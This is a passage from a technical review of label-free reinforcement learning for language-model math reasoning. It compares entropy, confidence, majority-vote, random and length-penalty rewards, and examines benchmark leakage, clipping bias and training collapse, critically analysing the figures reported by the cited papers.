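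With the same training recipe, the larger Qwen2.5-7B and 14B models collapsed at the start of training until Zhao, Kang and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more solutions. With these changes, the 7B model rose from 63.6% to 75.0% on MATH-500, the same score as when it was trained with true answers.

### Which tokens to reward

Before training, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the correlation between accuracy and the model's confidence in different sets of tokens, such as the first part of the solution, the last part, random tokens and the final answer. Confidence in the last part correlated with accuracy much more strongly than confidence in the first part.

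The model's confidence in the tokens of its final answer was a poor guide to correctness. This is probably because the answer usually repeats the result of the preceding line, so the model is nearly certain of it even when it is wrong. Confidence while the model is working toward the result is a better guide.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted each solution's tokens by self-certainty during training and used the average self-certainty of only one band as the reward. Rewarding the most certain tenth of tokens produced fast gains followed by a large decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain.

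The paper's method, SIF, compares solutions at several points in this ranking. A solution earns a reward only if it is more certain than most of the other solutions at enough of these points. SIF raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over twelve benchmarks from 24.0% to 39.2% by the end of training. Intuitor reached only 34.5%, even at the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. Training with true answers reached 36.1%.

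### One problem and ten steps

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one problem. They directly lowered the token entropy of the model's solutions for ten steps, with 64 solutions per step. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500 and from 44.1% to 70.3% on AMC.

The example Gao and colleagues print asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Its reference answer is 12.8 miles per hour, although the correct value is about 12.7. The error doesn't affect the training loss, which doesn't use the answer. But choosing the problem required an answer key, because they looked for the problem on which the model's correctness varied most between attempts. If the model is right with probability c, this variance is c(1 − c), which is largest when half the attempts are correct.

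The headline scores are also higher than a typical run would give. Changing only the random seed could change the average score by a factor of two. Gao and colleagues chose a training temperature of 0.5 for their main results partly because results varied more at that temperature, which allowed higher peaks. In 16 repeated runs, average accuracy peaked around step 10 and then fell, while entropy kept falling.

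A single problem about wind pressure can't teach a model much algebra or geometry. If ten training steps on it raise the MATH-500 score by 26 points, the model must already have had most of the ability, and training must have removed something that kept the model from using it. This fits the idea of "hidden knowledge", but the obstacle could be superficial.

### Learning the output format

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *No Free Lunch* that early gains come mostly from learning to present answers properly. Graders usually expect the final answer inside a box, so a model loses points if it omits the box or reaches the length limit before answering. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with confidence rewards and sorted its MATH-500 solutions by correctness and format.

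| Number of solutions | Before | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |
| All wrong answers | 205 | 206 | 235 |

In the first 20 steps, the number of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose by 28, but the total number of correct answers fell by two, so formatting accounts for the whole gain. By step 40, the total had fallen by another 28. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the step-40 total as 235, but their separate counts add up to 261, which matches the accuracy they report for that step. The model did lose reasoning ability, but only about half as much as they state.

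Results from other papers support this explanation. In the EMPO experiments, the 3B model began at 6.8% on MMLU-Pro, worse than random guessing among ten options, and reached 34.1% after training. Adding five worked examples to the untrained model's prompt gave 35.3%. The 7B model scored 32.1% originally, 46.8% with the examples and 50.1% after EMPO training, so the examples alone produced most of the gain.

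Starting scores also differ greatly between papers. For the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Agarwal and colleagues report 43.8% on MATH-500, Gao and colleagues report 53.0%, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues report 64.8% on their MATH test, where they found that a system prompt helped. The scores after training are closer together, at 70.8%, 78.8% and 78.0%. Much of the apparent gain therefore depends on how well the prompt and grader suit the untrained model.

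Intuitor's gains on code may have a similar source. In one published example, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B returned the template line "YOUR CODE HERE" instead of a program, and so did the model trained on true answers for another problem. The Intuitor model wrote programs. This improvement is useful, but it is mainly in following instructions.

### Losing the words for doubt

*No Free Lunch* also offers an explanation for the later decline. Words such as "but", "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" often mark places where a model reconsiders a step. Entropy is high at these places because many continuations are plausible, so training the model to lower entropy discourages these words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that this at first reduces pointless hesitation but later prevents the model from catching its mistakes.

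One of their examples shows both effects. The task is to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The original Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training with an entropy reward, the model gave a short, correct solution. After 80 steps, it added the coefficients incorrectly, wrote −5x + 3 and stopped without checking.

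Results under different length limits also support this. Solutions could have up to 3,072 tokens on MATH-500 and up to 20,480 on AIME 2025. With an entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500 over 80 steps but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME. Shorter reasoning should help more when the token limit is lower. However, the AIME result involves only a few problems, and AIME is also much harder than MATH-500.

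Counts of the 14 words they tracked give weaker support. With self-certainty as the reward, the words' frequency in Qwen2.5-3B's solutions fell from 0.007 to 0.004 in the first 20 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 was rising. By step 80 the frequency had fallen only slightly further, to 0.003, but accuracy had dropped from 58.3% to 45.4%. In Qwen3-4B the frequency did not fall between steps 20 and 80, but accuracy still declined. The later results of Lu and colleagues also fit this account poorly. Words that mark hesitation should be common among the least certain tokens, yet rewarding certainty on those tokens did less lasting damage than rewarding it on the most certain ones.

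### Format or correctness

The format explanation doesn't require confidence to track correctness, although that is the usual justification for confidence rewards. A reward that favored concise, properly finished solutions would help in the same way even if it could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. These gains should be small for models that already format their answers well, and should disappear if the grader accepts any format and allows enough space to finish the answer.

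Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found support for the first prediction in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Training with self-certainty as the reward lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 63.6% to 62.1% after 20 steps and to 49.6% after 80. They also blended the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends that were mostly base model started with higher entropy and gained more from training. They take this as evidence that initial entropy determines the gain, but the blends also differ in how well they follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

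RENT provides the best evidence that format is not the whole explanation. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared it with a reward that only checks whether the answer has the right format. They trained and tested on the same problems, except on GSM8K.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
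| Format reward only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

Across five models and five benchmarks, RENT beat the format reward in 22 of 25 comparisons. On MATH-500, one model that already followed instructions gained 6.1 points with RENT and 1.2 with the format reward. In the Intuitor experiments, a random reward severely degraded Qwen2.5-3B, so the content of the reward mattered in that setting.

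The remaining gain could still come from habits other than format, such as working in clear steps, which a model could learn without identifying the right answer to any particular problem. EMPO's results with repeated sampling suggest that training mainly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. The trained model was more likely than the original to solve a problem within a few attempts, but the original caught up and sometimes did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

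A direct test would compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem, after removing those with formatting errors, and count how often the right one gets the higher reward. In a similar comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the best scoring method rated right solutions above wrong ones modestly more often than the reverse. This provides some signal at the start of training, but training changes the model that computes the score. When Lu and colleagues continued training Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Intuitor, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on validation problems fell to zero.

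## Whether the gains extend beyond Qwen models and mathematics

In vision, the best-known gains depended on corrupted images and on networks with batch normalization. Most results on language models so far also come from a narrow setting. The models are usually from Alibaba's Qwen family, and they are trained on math problems and tested on MATH-500, AMC and AIME.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

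Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the reward contributes in this setting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule that decided which solutions received a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | A solution gets 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
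| Majority votes | it matches the original model's most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding solutions by coin flip, regardless of correctness, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding true answers. For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the majority answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. Training on these errors alone kept more than 80% of the gain from training on the model's own answers to all the problems. Press and colleagues similarly adapted a classifier only to images it had misclassified.

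The results on newer problems were less striking. On AIME 2024, the random, incorrect and format rewards each added about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, true answers had a clear lead, and every other reward changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the reward used true answers. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random, incorrect and format rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL, the majority-vote method described earlier, on all ten models. It improved the Qwen models but, with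 few exceptions, not the others.

### Why random rewards helped Qwen

Before training with the random reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was correct in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. The training raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%.

Shao and colleagues checked whether the code mattered by making every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain about 70% as large as the one from training with random rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which often wrote code but was less accurate when it did. For that model, nearly all the gain from training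 came from problems on which it stopped using code.

Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from solutions containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for matching incorrect labels worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that incorrect labels are often close to the right answer, or that rewarding matches to them still rewards the model for giving a readable answer.

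Random rewards can favor some habits over others, a bias that Shao and colleagues trace to clipping. Clipping is a standard part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move while the model takes several gradient steps on one batch. Without it, random rewards would favor no habit, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a coin flip is as likely to push a given solution down as up. Suppose the limits on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one are 0.8 and 1.2. Between these limits, the random pushes cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping turns off the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below 0.8, it does the reverse.

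For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward corrections roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the model never reaches the upper limit, and only the upward correction can occur. On average, random rewards with clipping therefore make likely tokens more likely, which is an unintended form of sharpening.

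When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. This supports their account, but debate about clipping continued.

### What a random-reward control can show

A random reward is a useful control for a label-free method because it removes the information in the reward and keeps everything else the same. If random rewards raise accuracy by 21 points and majority votes raise it by 27, the 27-point gain alone can't establish that the votes track correctness. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running such controls and testing on several model families.

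The six-point difference between the two runs isn't a reliable measure of what the votes contributed, though, because both runs may be approaching the same ceiling by different routes. True answers gained only two points more than votes, which left little room for a better reward to improve the score. Random rewards also aren't a neutral baseline, because they can sharpen a model through clipping. A confidence reward that only matches them might still work by sharpening.

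More direct evidence that votes carry information comes from Wilson and colleagues, who found that the match between updates from votes and from true answers also held for two Llama models. They measured it before any clipping, when a random reward doesn't push the model in any direction on average. Votes may therefore be informative on Llama even though random rewards fail there. That failure makes Llama better than Qwen for testing votes, because a gain from votes would be harder to attribute to a habit that any reward brings out.

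### Benchmark problems in the training data

Another possible explanation is that Qwen was trained on the benchmark problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Problems completed exactly (%) | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
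|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems but only 2% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems. The model very likely saw many of the MATH-500 problems in training.

TTRL's headline results come from the same three benchmarks that have leaked problems. Leakage is a particular concern for label-free methods because if a model remembers the correct answer, its samples will tend to agree on it, and agreement will look like a better guide to correctness than it would be on new problems.

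Wu and colleagues randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, separately for expressions with five and ten steps. When rewards were based on true answers, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original. Random rewards and rewards based on wrong majority answers gave small, unstable gains at best, and these faded as the expressions got longer. Rewarding wrong solutions and penalizing right ones quickly ruined the model.

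Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains from spurious rewards. I think the truncation test is convincing evidence of leakage, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't fully support the stronger conclusion. Besides being new, long decimal calculations may offer less scope than competition problems for habits such as writing code, and the model is less sure of each token, which weakens the clipping bias. The true-answer reward also gave partial credit for close answers, because a simple right-or-wrong reward had made training unstable. Wu and colleagues did not try ordinary majority votes or entropy rewards on the new problems, so we can learn little from the experiment about how those would do.

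The apparent gain from training also seems to come partly from the chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question. The template greatly reduced the accuracy of the untrained Qwen base models, and much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain only restored the accuracy it already had without the template.

### The dispute over random rewards

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both main explanations. They derive a bound on the clipping bias and argue that it is too small to act as a learning signal. They agree that clipping lowers the model's entropy, making it more confident, but find that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report that random rewards improve Llama and QwQ models with up to 32 billion parameters, and contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain those gains. They propose instead that the effect depends on how strong the model already is.

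Chen and colleagues cite other experiments, by Oertell and colleagues (2025), in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains reported elsewhere to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

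Whichever explanation is right, a rise in a Qwen2.5-Math model's MATH-500 score is weak evidence that the label-free reward identified correct solutions.

### Scarce, noisy and label-free rewards

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) reports a broader test on four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama Instruct models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on mathematics, science (physics, chemistry and biology) and graph problems, which are generated puzzles that rarely appear in training data. Each batch of solutions produced only one update, so clipping should have had little effect.

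They compared three kinds of weak supervision. The first used true answers to as few as eight problems. The second used an answer key in which they had replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. The third used no answer key and based the reward on either majority votes over 16 samples or self-certainty, the confidence reward from Intuitor.

Every setting used only problems that the model had solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. Selecting them requires an answer key, so even the "label-free" runs used labels to choose the problems. This selection should also have made those runs easier, since the model could already solve each problem some of the time.

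The table shows some of the results. Its second column gives the number of updates before the reward stopped rising when the model trained on eight problems with true answers.

| Model and domain | Updates until reward levels off | Wrong labels tolerated | Majority votes | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 302 | Up to 70% | Gain | Collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | 268 | Up to 70% | Gain | Collapse |
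| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 55 | About 30% | Loss | Loss |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graph problems | About 150 | About 30% | – | – |

Training on eight problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 29.7 points. A run with 2,048 problems was doing no better by the time its reward leveled off. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 10.8 points before its reward leveled off.

The label-free rewards did much worse than the noisy ones. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

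Qwen models could learn science from an answer key that was mostly wrong. The wrong labels were the model's own popular mistakes, as they are when a majority vote goes wrong. But the key stayed fixed, and at least 30% of it was correct. A majority vote changes with the model, so the model can raise its reward by changing its answers until they agree. The share of wrong labels at the start is therefore a poor predictor of whether voting will work.

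### The answer 0

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science with majority votes, its accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Rahman and colleagues print two of its solutions from step 846.

In the first, the task is to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a given concentration. The model correctly calculated that it needed 0.2 moles, or 68.4 grams at 342 grams per mole, but gave its final answer as 0. In the second, a wheel turns under a constant torque τ₀ against a friction of kω, where ω is its speed. The model correctly derived a maximum speed of τ₀/k, but again gave 0 as its final answer.

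Both solutions earned the full reward because every other solution to the same problem also gave 0 as the final answer. According to Rahman and colleagues, the model now gave this answer to every problem.

In these two examples, at least, the reasoning was intact and only the last line was wrong, although accuracy on final answers would suggest that the model had lost its scientific knowledge. A reader would notice the error at once, but a program that compares final answers would report perfect agreement.

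### Which starting models succeed

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property of the starting model that predicts success. The time until the reward levels off is one candidate, since the models that learned slowly on eight problems also coped best with noisy labels. But measuring it requires a training run with true answers.

The diversity of a model's solutions was a poor predictor of failure. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, but they lacked faithfulness, which here means that the written reasoning supports the final answer, whether or not that answer is right. Rahman and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to judge faithfulness. On mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers did not follow from its reasoning, which suggests that it was memorizing the answers to its training problems. The best predictor across all three domains was the variety of a model's faithful solutions.

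Each faithfulness measurement used only eight problems, with 16 solutions per problem. Other AI judges agreed with o3 fairly well, and a small human check found what Rahman and colleagues call fair agreement.

The base version of Llama-3.2-3B improved under all three kinds of weak supervision, including majority votes, after two extra stages of training. It was first pre-trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. When the fine-tuning examples contained only final solutions, without the reasoning, the model didn't learn from majority votes, even after the same extra pre-training.

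The Llama architecture therefore doesn't prevent label-free training from working. The experiment is weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, because fine-tuning on long reasoning changes many things at once, including how the model checks its work and how much it writes. It also still requires labels at an earlier stage, since Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

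Gradient measurements by Wilson and colleagues suggest that the extra training might help what a model learns from some problems carry over to others. They split the training problems in half and compared the updates that true answers would produce on each half. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was between 0.61 and 0.84 for the Qwen models but only 0.37 and 0.44 for the two Llama models. Learning therefore carries over less from one set of problems to another in a Llama model, even when every label is right, which leaves the model more exposed to the direct effect of a wrong vote.

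### A length penalty that beats confidence

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, compared four models at different stages of training for reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but not specifically for long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that learned to reason from a stronger model's output. The other two are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode.

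Besides entropy rewards, the experiments included a penalty on length alone, −T/T_max, where T is the number of tokens in the solution and T_max is the limit of about 4,000. This reward uses neither the answer nor the model's confidence. The table gives single-sample accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
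|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 24.9 |
| True answers | 51.0 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 26.4 |
| Entropy, summed over tokens | 52.2 | 60.7 | 44.4 | Collapse |
| Entropy, averaged over tokens | 51.2 | 55.7 | 44.0 | Collapse |
| Length penalty | 52.7 | 63.1 | 44.7 | Collapse |

The Qwen3 models improved a great deal, the distilled Llama gained less than a point before collapsing, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start. Every label-free run eventually collapsed, so the scores come from the version of each model that did best on validation problems, and choosing that version requires knowing the correct answers.

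On both Qwen3 models, the length penalty did better than any confidence reward, and slightly better than training with true answers. Summed entropy, which also penalizes length, did better than averaged entropy, which doesn't. When Zhang and colleagues tested a reward that favored both confidence and longer solutions, all the models collapsed.

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored lower than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, probably because it reached the output limit before finishing many of its solutions rather than because it was less capable. On AIME 2026, doubling the limit to about 8,000 tokens raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 9.2% to 28.1%. At the higher limit, training with the length penalty raised accuracy further, to 50.0%, though some solutions may still have been cut off.

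AIME 2026 is newer than all four models, so leaked problems can't explain these gains. Label-free training can improve a Qwen model on problems it has never seen. But the length penalty is an even more targeted control than a random reward, because it shows that a model can gain more than 20 points by learning to finish within the token limit. An experiment with a tight limit can't attribute such a gain to confidence without ruling out this explanation.

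### Coverage by model family and domain

The next table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Votes" means majority-vote rewards, and the science column covers problems without multiple-choice options. A dash means that no study discussed so far reports a label-free result for that model family and domain.

| Starting model, year of release | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Graph problems |
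|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 2024 | Large gains with votes and entropy, on partly leaked benchmarks | Gain with votes, collapse with self-certainty | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 2024 | Gains in short runs, often followed by decline | Brief gain with votes, then collapse | Gain after training on mathematics | – |
| Qwen3, 2025 | Gains, including on AIME 2026 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Instruct, 2024 | Mixed with votes, little gain or collapse with confidence rewards | – | – | – |
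| R1-Distill-Llama, 2025 | Gain of less than one point, then collapse | – | – | – |
| OLMo 2, 2024 | No clear gain with votes | – | – | – |

The entry for Llama is mixed because the studies disagree. TTRL modestly raised the average accuracy of two Llama models, but Rahman and colleagues found that training on votes made one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, worse. They trained on problems separate from the test, whereas TTRL trained on the test problems themselves.

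Most of the table outside mathematics is empty. The only programming entry comes from Intuitor. The graph column is empty because Rahman and colleagues report only runs with true or partly wrong answer keys for those tasks. Multiple-choice science adds little evidence of gains beyond mathematics, since TTRL had only small effects on GPQA-Diamond.

The three studies that compared model families most directly used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The largest model in any of the reinforcement learning experiments discussed so far had 32 billion, and all of them date from 2024 or 2025. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

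## What happens when training on majority votes continues

Many label-free runs improve a language model for a while and then ruin it. He et al. studied this pattern with a theorem about repeated majority votes and a large set of training runs. The theorem resembles an earlier theory of sharpening, except that the target changes with the model under repeated voting instead of staying fixed.

### Sharpening toward a fixed target

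In 2024, Huang and colleagues defined sharpening as any process that moves a model toward outputs with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Their main example is the log probability that the original model gives to a whole solution. Write π₀(y) for that probability. Maximizing the average self-reward, minus a penalty of strength β for leaving the original model, gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(log π₀(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β).

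The best policy therefore raises each original probability to a power, as in the two-question example. With β = 1 the power is 2, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most probable solution.

In this theory, a model counts as sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the most probable solution. That solution need not be correct. Huang and colleagues tested experimentally whether probable solutions are also good. They drew 50 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest probability under the original model. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding.

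The theory also shows that sharpening can require many samples. A solution with probability 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand samples, and a method that learns only from the original model's samples can't favor a solution it never draws. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples such a method needs grows in proportion to the average of 1/π₀(y*), where y* is the most probable solution.

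Here the original model sets the target once. TTRL, the majority-vote method described earlier, takes a new vote after every update, so the model being trained keeps resetting its own target.

### How repeated votes multiply the odds

The same kind of objective applies to majority votes. As we saw earlier, the best policy multiplies the probability of majority solutions by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If the majority answer currently has probability p, its new probability is

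p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In terms of odds, this becomes

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

Each idealized step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, which is about 2.72 when β = 1. A majority answer with probability 0.40 has odds of 0.67. Over three steps, the odds grow to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, and the probability rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. Once the probability is close to 1, each further step shrinks the gap between it and 1 to about 37% of its previous size.

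This growth occurs only if the reference policy, the model used to calculate the distance penalty, is refreshed. In the derivation by He and colleagues, the current model becomes the new reference at every step. If the reference remains the original model and the majority answer doesn't change, every round has the same best policy, and the process stops at 0.64. Refreshing the reference k times has the same effect as dividing β by k.

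The training runs don't match either version exactly. By default they had no penalty, so only the size of the gradient steps limited how far the model moved. When He and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the reward and the penalty conflicted, which made training less stable. A simpler explanation is that β = 0.005 makes the factor in the formula e^200, so even with a fixed reference, the best policy leaves almost no probability for any other answer.

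### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each real update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the idealized one. It wouldn't be enough for every update to make the majority answer more probable, because a probability that rises from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575, with each gain half the last, never gets past 0.60. Smaller updates that still cover the minimum fraction slow the process but don't change where it ends.

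He and colleagues checked these assumptions on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. But its odds didn't grow by a constant factor. On one problem they grew by an average of 18% per step over the whole run, but by about 60% per step between steps 15 and 20.

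These conditions favor the theorem much more than ordinary training does. With 1,024 samples, chance has little effect on the vote, and with only one problem, training on other problems can't change the model's answer. In full runs, majorities do change. Lin and colleagues followed problems on which the correct answer won most votes early in TTRL training and almost none later. In one experiment, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* relabeled a model's solutions after 20 steps using the majority votes of the frozen original model. The old labels were nearly as accurate as current ones but produced a much weaker update. If majorities never changed, the two sets of labels would be the same.

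The theorem also doesn't predict a collapse. Full sharpening brings accuracy on the training problems to the model's initial majority accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-sample accuracy. The theorem by itself therefore implies that accuracy rises and then levels off.

Real runs can end well above or well below this level. In a comparison by He and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% by majority vote over 1,024 samples, while single solutions from the model after TTRL scored 68.1%. They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported the same 68.1% for AMC and only 40.2% for AIME, so the label is probably a mistake. Either way, the trained model ended about 17 points above the level the theorem implies.

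By contrast, He and colleagues generated solutions to 1,024 problems once, took one majority vote on each, and made 1,024 updates toward those same votes. The model came to agree with every vote, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that the idealized step is achievable. The result does confirm that the model can reach full agreement with the votes, but the formula doesn't imply that it should lose its ability to solve other problems.

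### Rise and decline on 17,000 problems

The main runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each step used eight solutions to each of 64 problems and made one update, so a full pass took about 265 steps. He and colleagues ran the same training with true answers for comparison and tested both models with 32 solutions per problem.

Early on, training on majority votes worked as well as training on true answers, or slightly better, on all three test sets. Later, reward accuracy and test accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The model's entropy also fell faster than it did with true answers. The early gains were small in absolute terms, since even with true answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at roughly 10% or less.

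He and colleagues then varied one setting at a time:

| Change from the default | Result with majority votes |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 1.0 | Faster sharpening, unstable label accuracy |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, but a lower peak |
| 16 solutions per problem instead of 8 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 solutions per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
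| 64 small updates per step instead of one | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | Collapse about 40 steps later |

With the most stable combination of settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

The result for 64 updates per step is less dramatic when measured in updates instead of steps. Twenty of those steps contain 1,280 updates, which is more than the most stable run made before it collapsed, so these settings did not clearly cause collapse in fewer updates.

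Sampling more solutions makes the vote a better estimate of the model's most common answer, but this doesn't help when that answer is wrong. With few solutions, a correct answer that is the model's second most common sometimes wins the vote by chance and earns a reward, which slows the drift toward the wrong answer.

GRPO's scaling of rewards may add to this. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that as agreement grows, GRPO gives each agreeing solution less credit and penalizes each dissenting one more. If seven of eight solutions agree, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the dissenter gets −2.65. If 31 of 32 agree, the figures are +0.18 and −5.57. If a model gives the majority answer 95% of the time, eight solutions will all agree in 66% of cases, leaving nothing to learn from, but 32 solutions will all agree in only 19%. A larger group is therefore more likely to include dissenters,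 which GRPO penalizes even if they are correct.

### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues also trained the same model with four confidence rewards, tuning the settings for each one separately.

| Reward | What happened during one pass |
|---|---|
| Majority votes | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, with little gain to begin with |
| Product of the token probabilities | Solutions became very short |
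| Average log probability per token | Solutions filled up with repeated text |
| Negative average token entropy | Solutions filled up with repeated text |

We would expect the last three failures from the formulas for these rewards. Majority votes avoid both problems because they depend only on the final answer.

Self-certainty was the least sensitive to settings. With anywhere from 4 to 32 solutions per problem, accuracy neither collapsed nor improved much. This seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' finding that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. The runs here covered a single pass, so they may have ended too soon for collapse to appear.

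Self-certainty is also an exception in the theory. He et al. sketch a proof that the other rewards lead to the same kind of sharpening, because each gives a higher reward to outputs the model already prefers. Self-certainty can give a higher score to a solution the model considers less likely. They expect self-certainty to sharpen the model too, but their argument doesn't establish this.

### Training on one problem at a time

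To see how sharpening affects the model's answers to individual problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 rounds, with the average log probability per token as the reward. They tracked the model's answer under greedy decoding.

Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, a net gain of one. On the other 22, as mentioned earlier, training only strengthened the initial preference.

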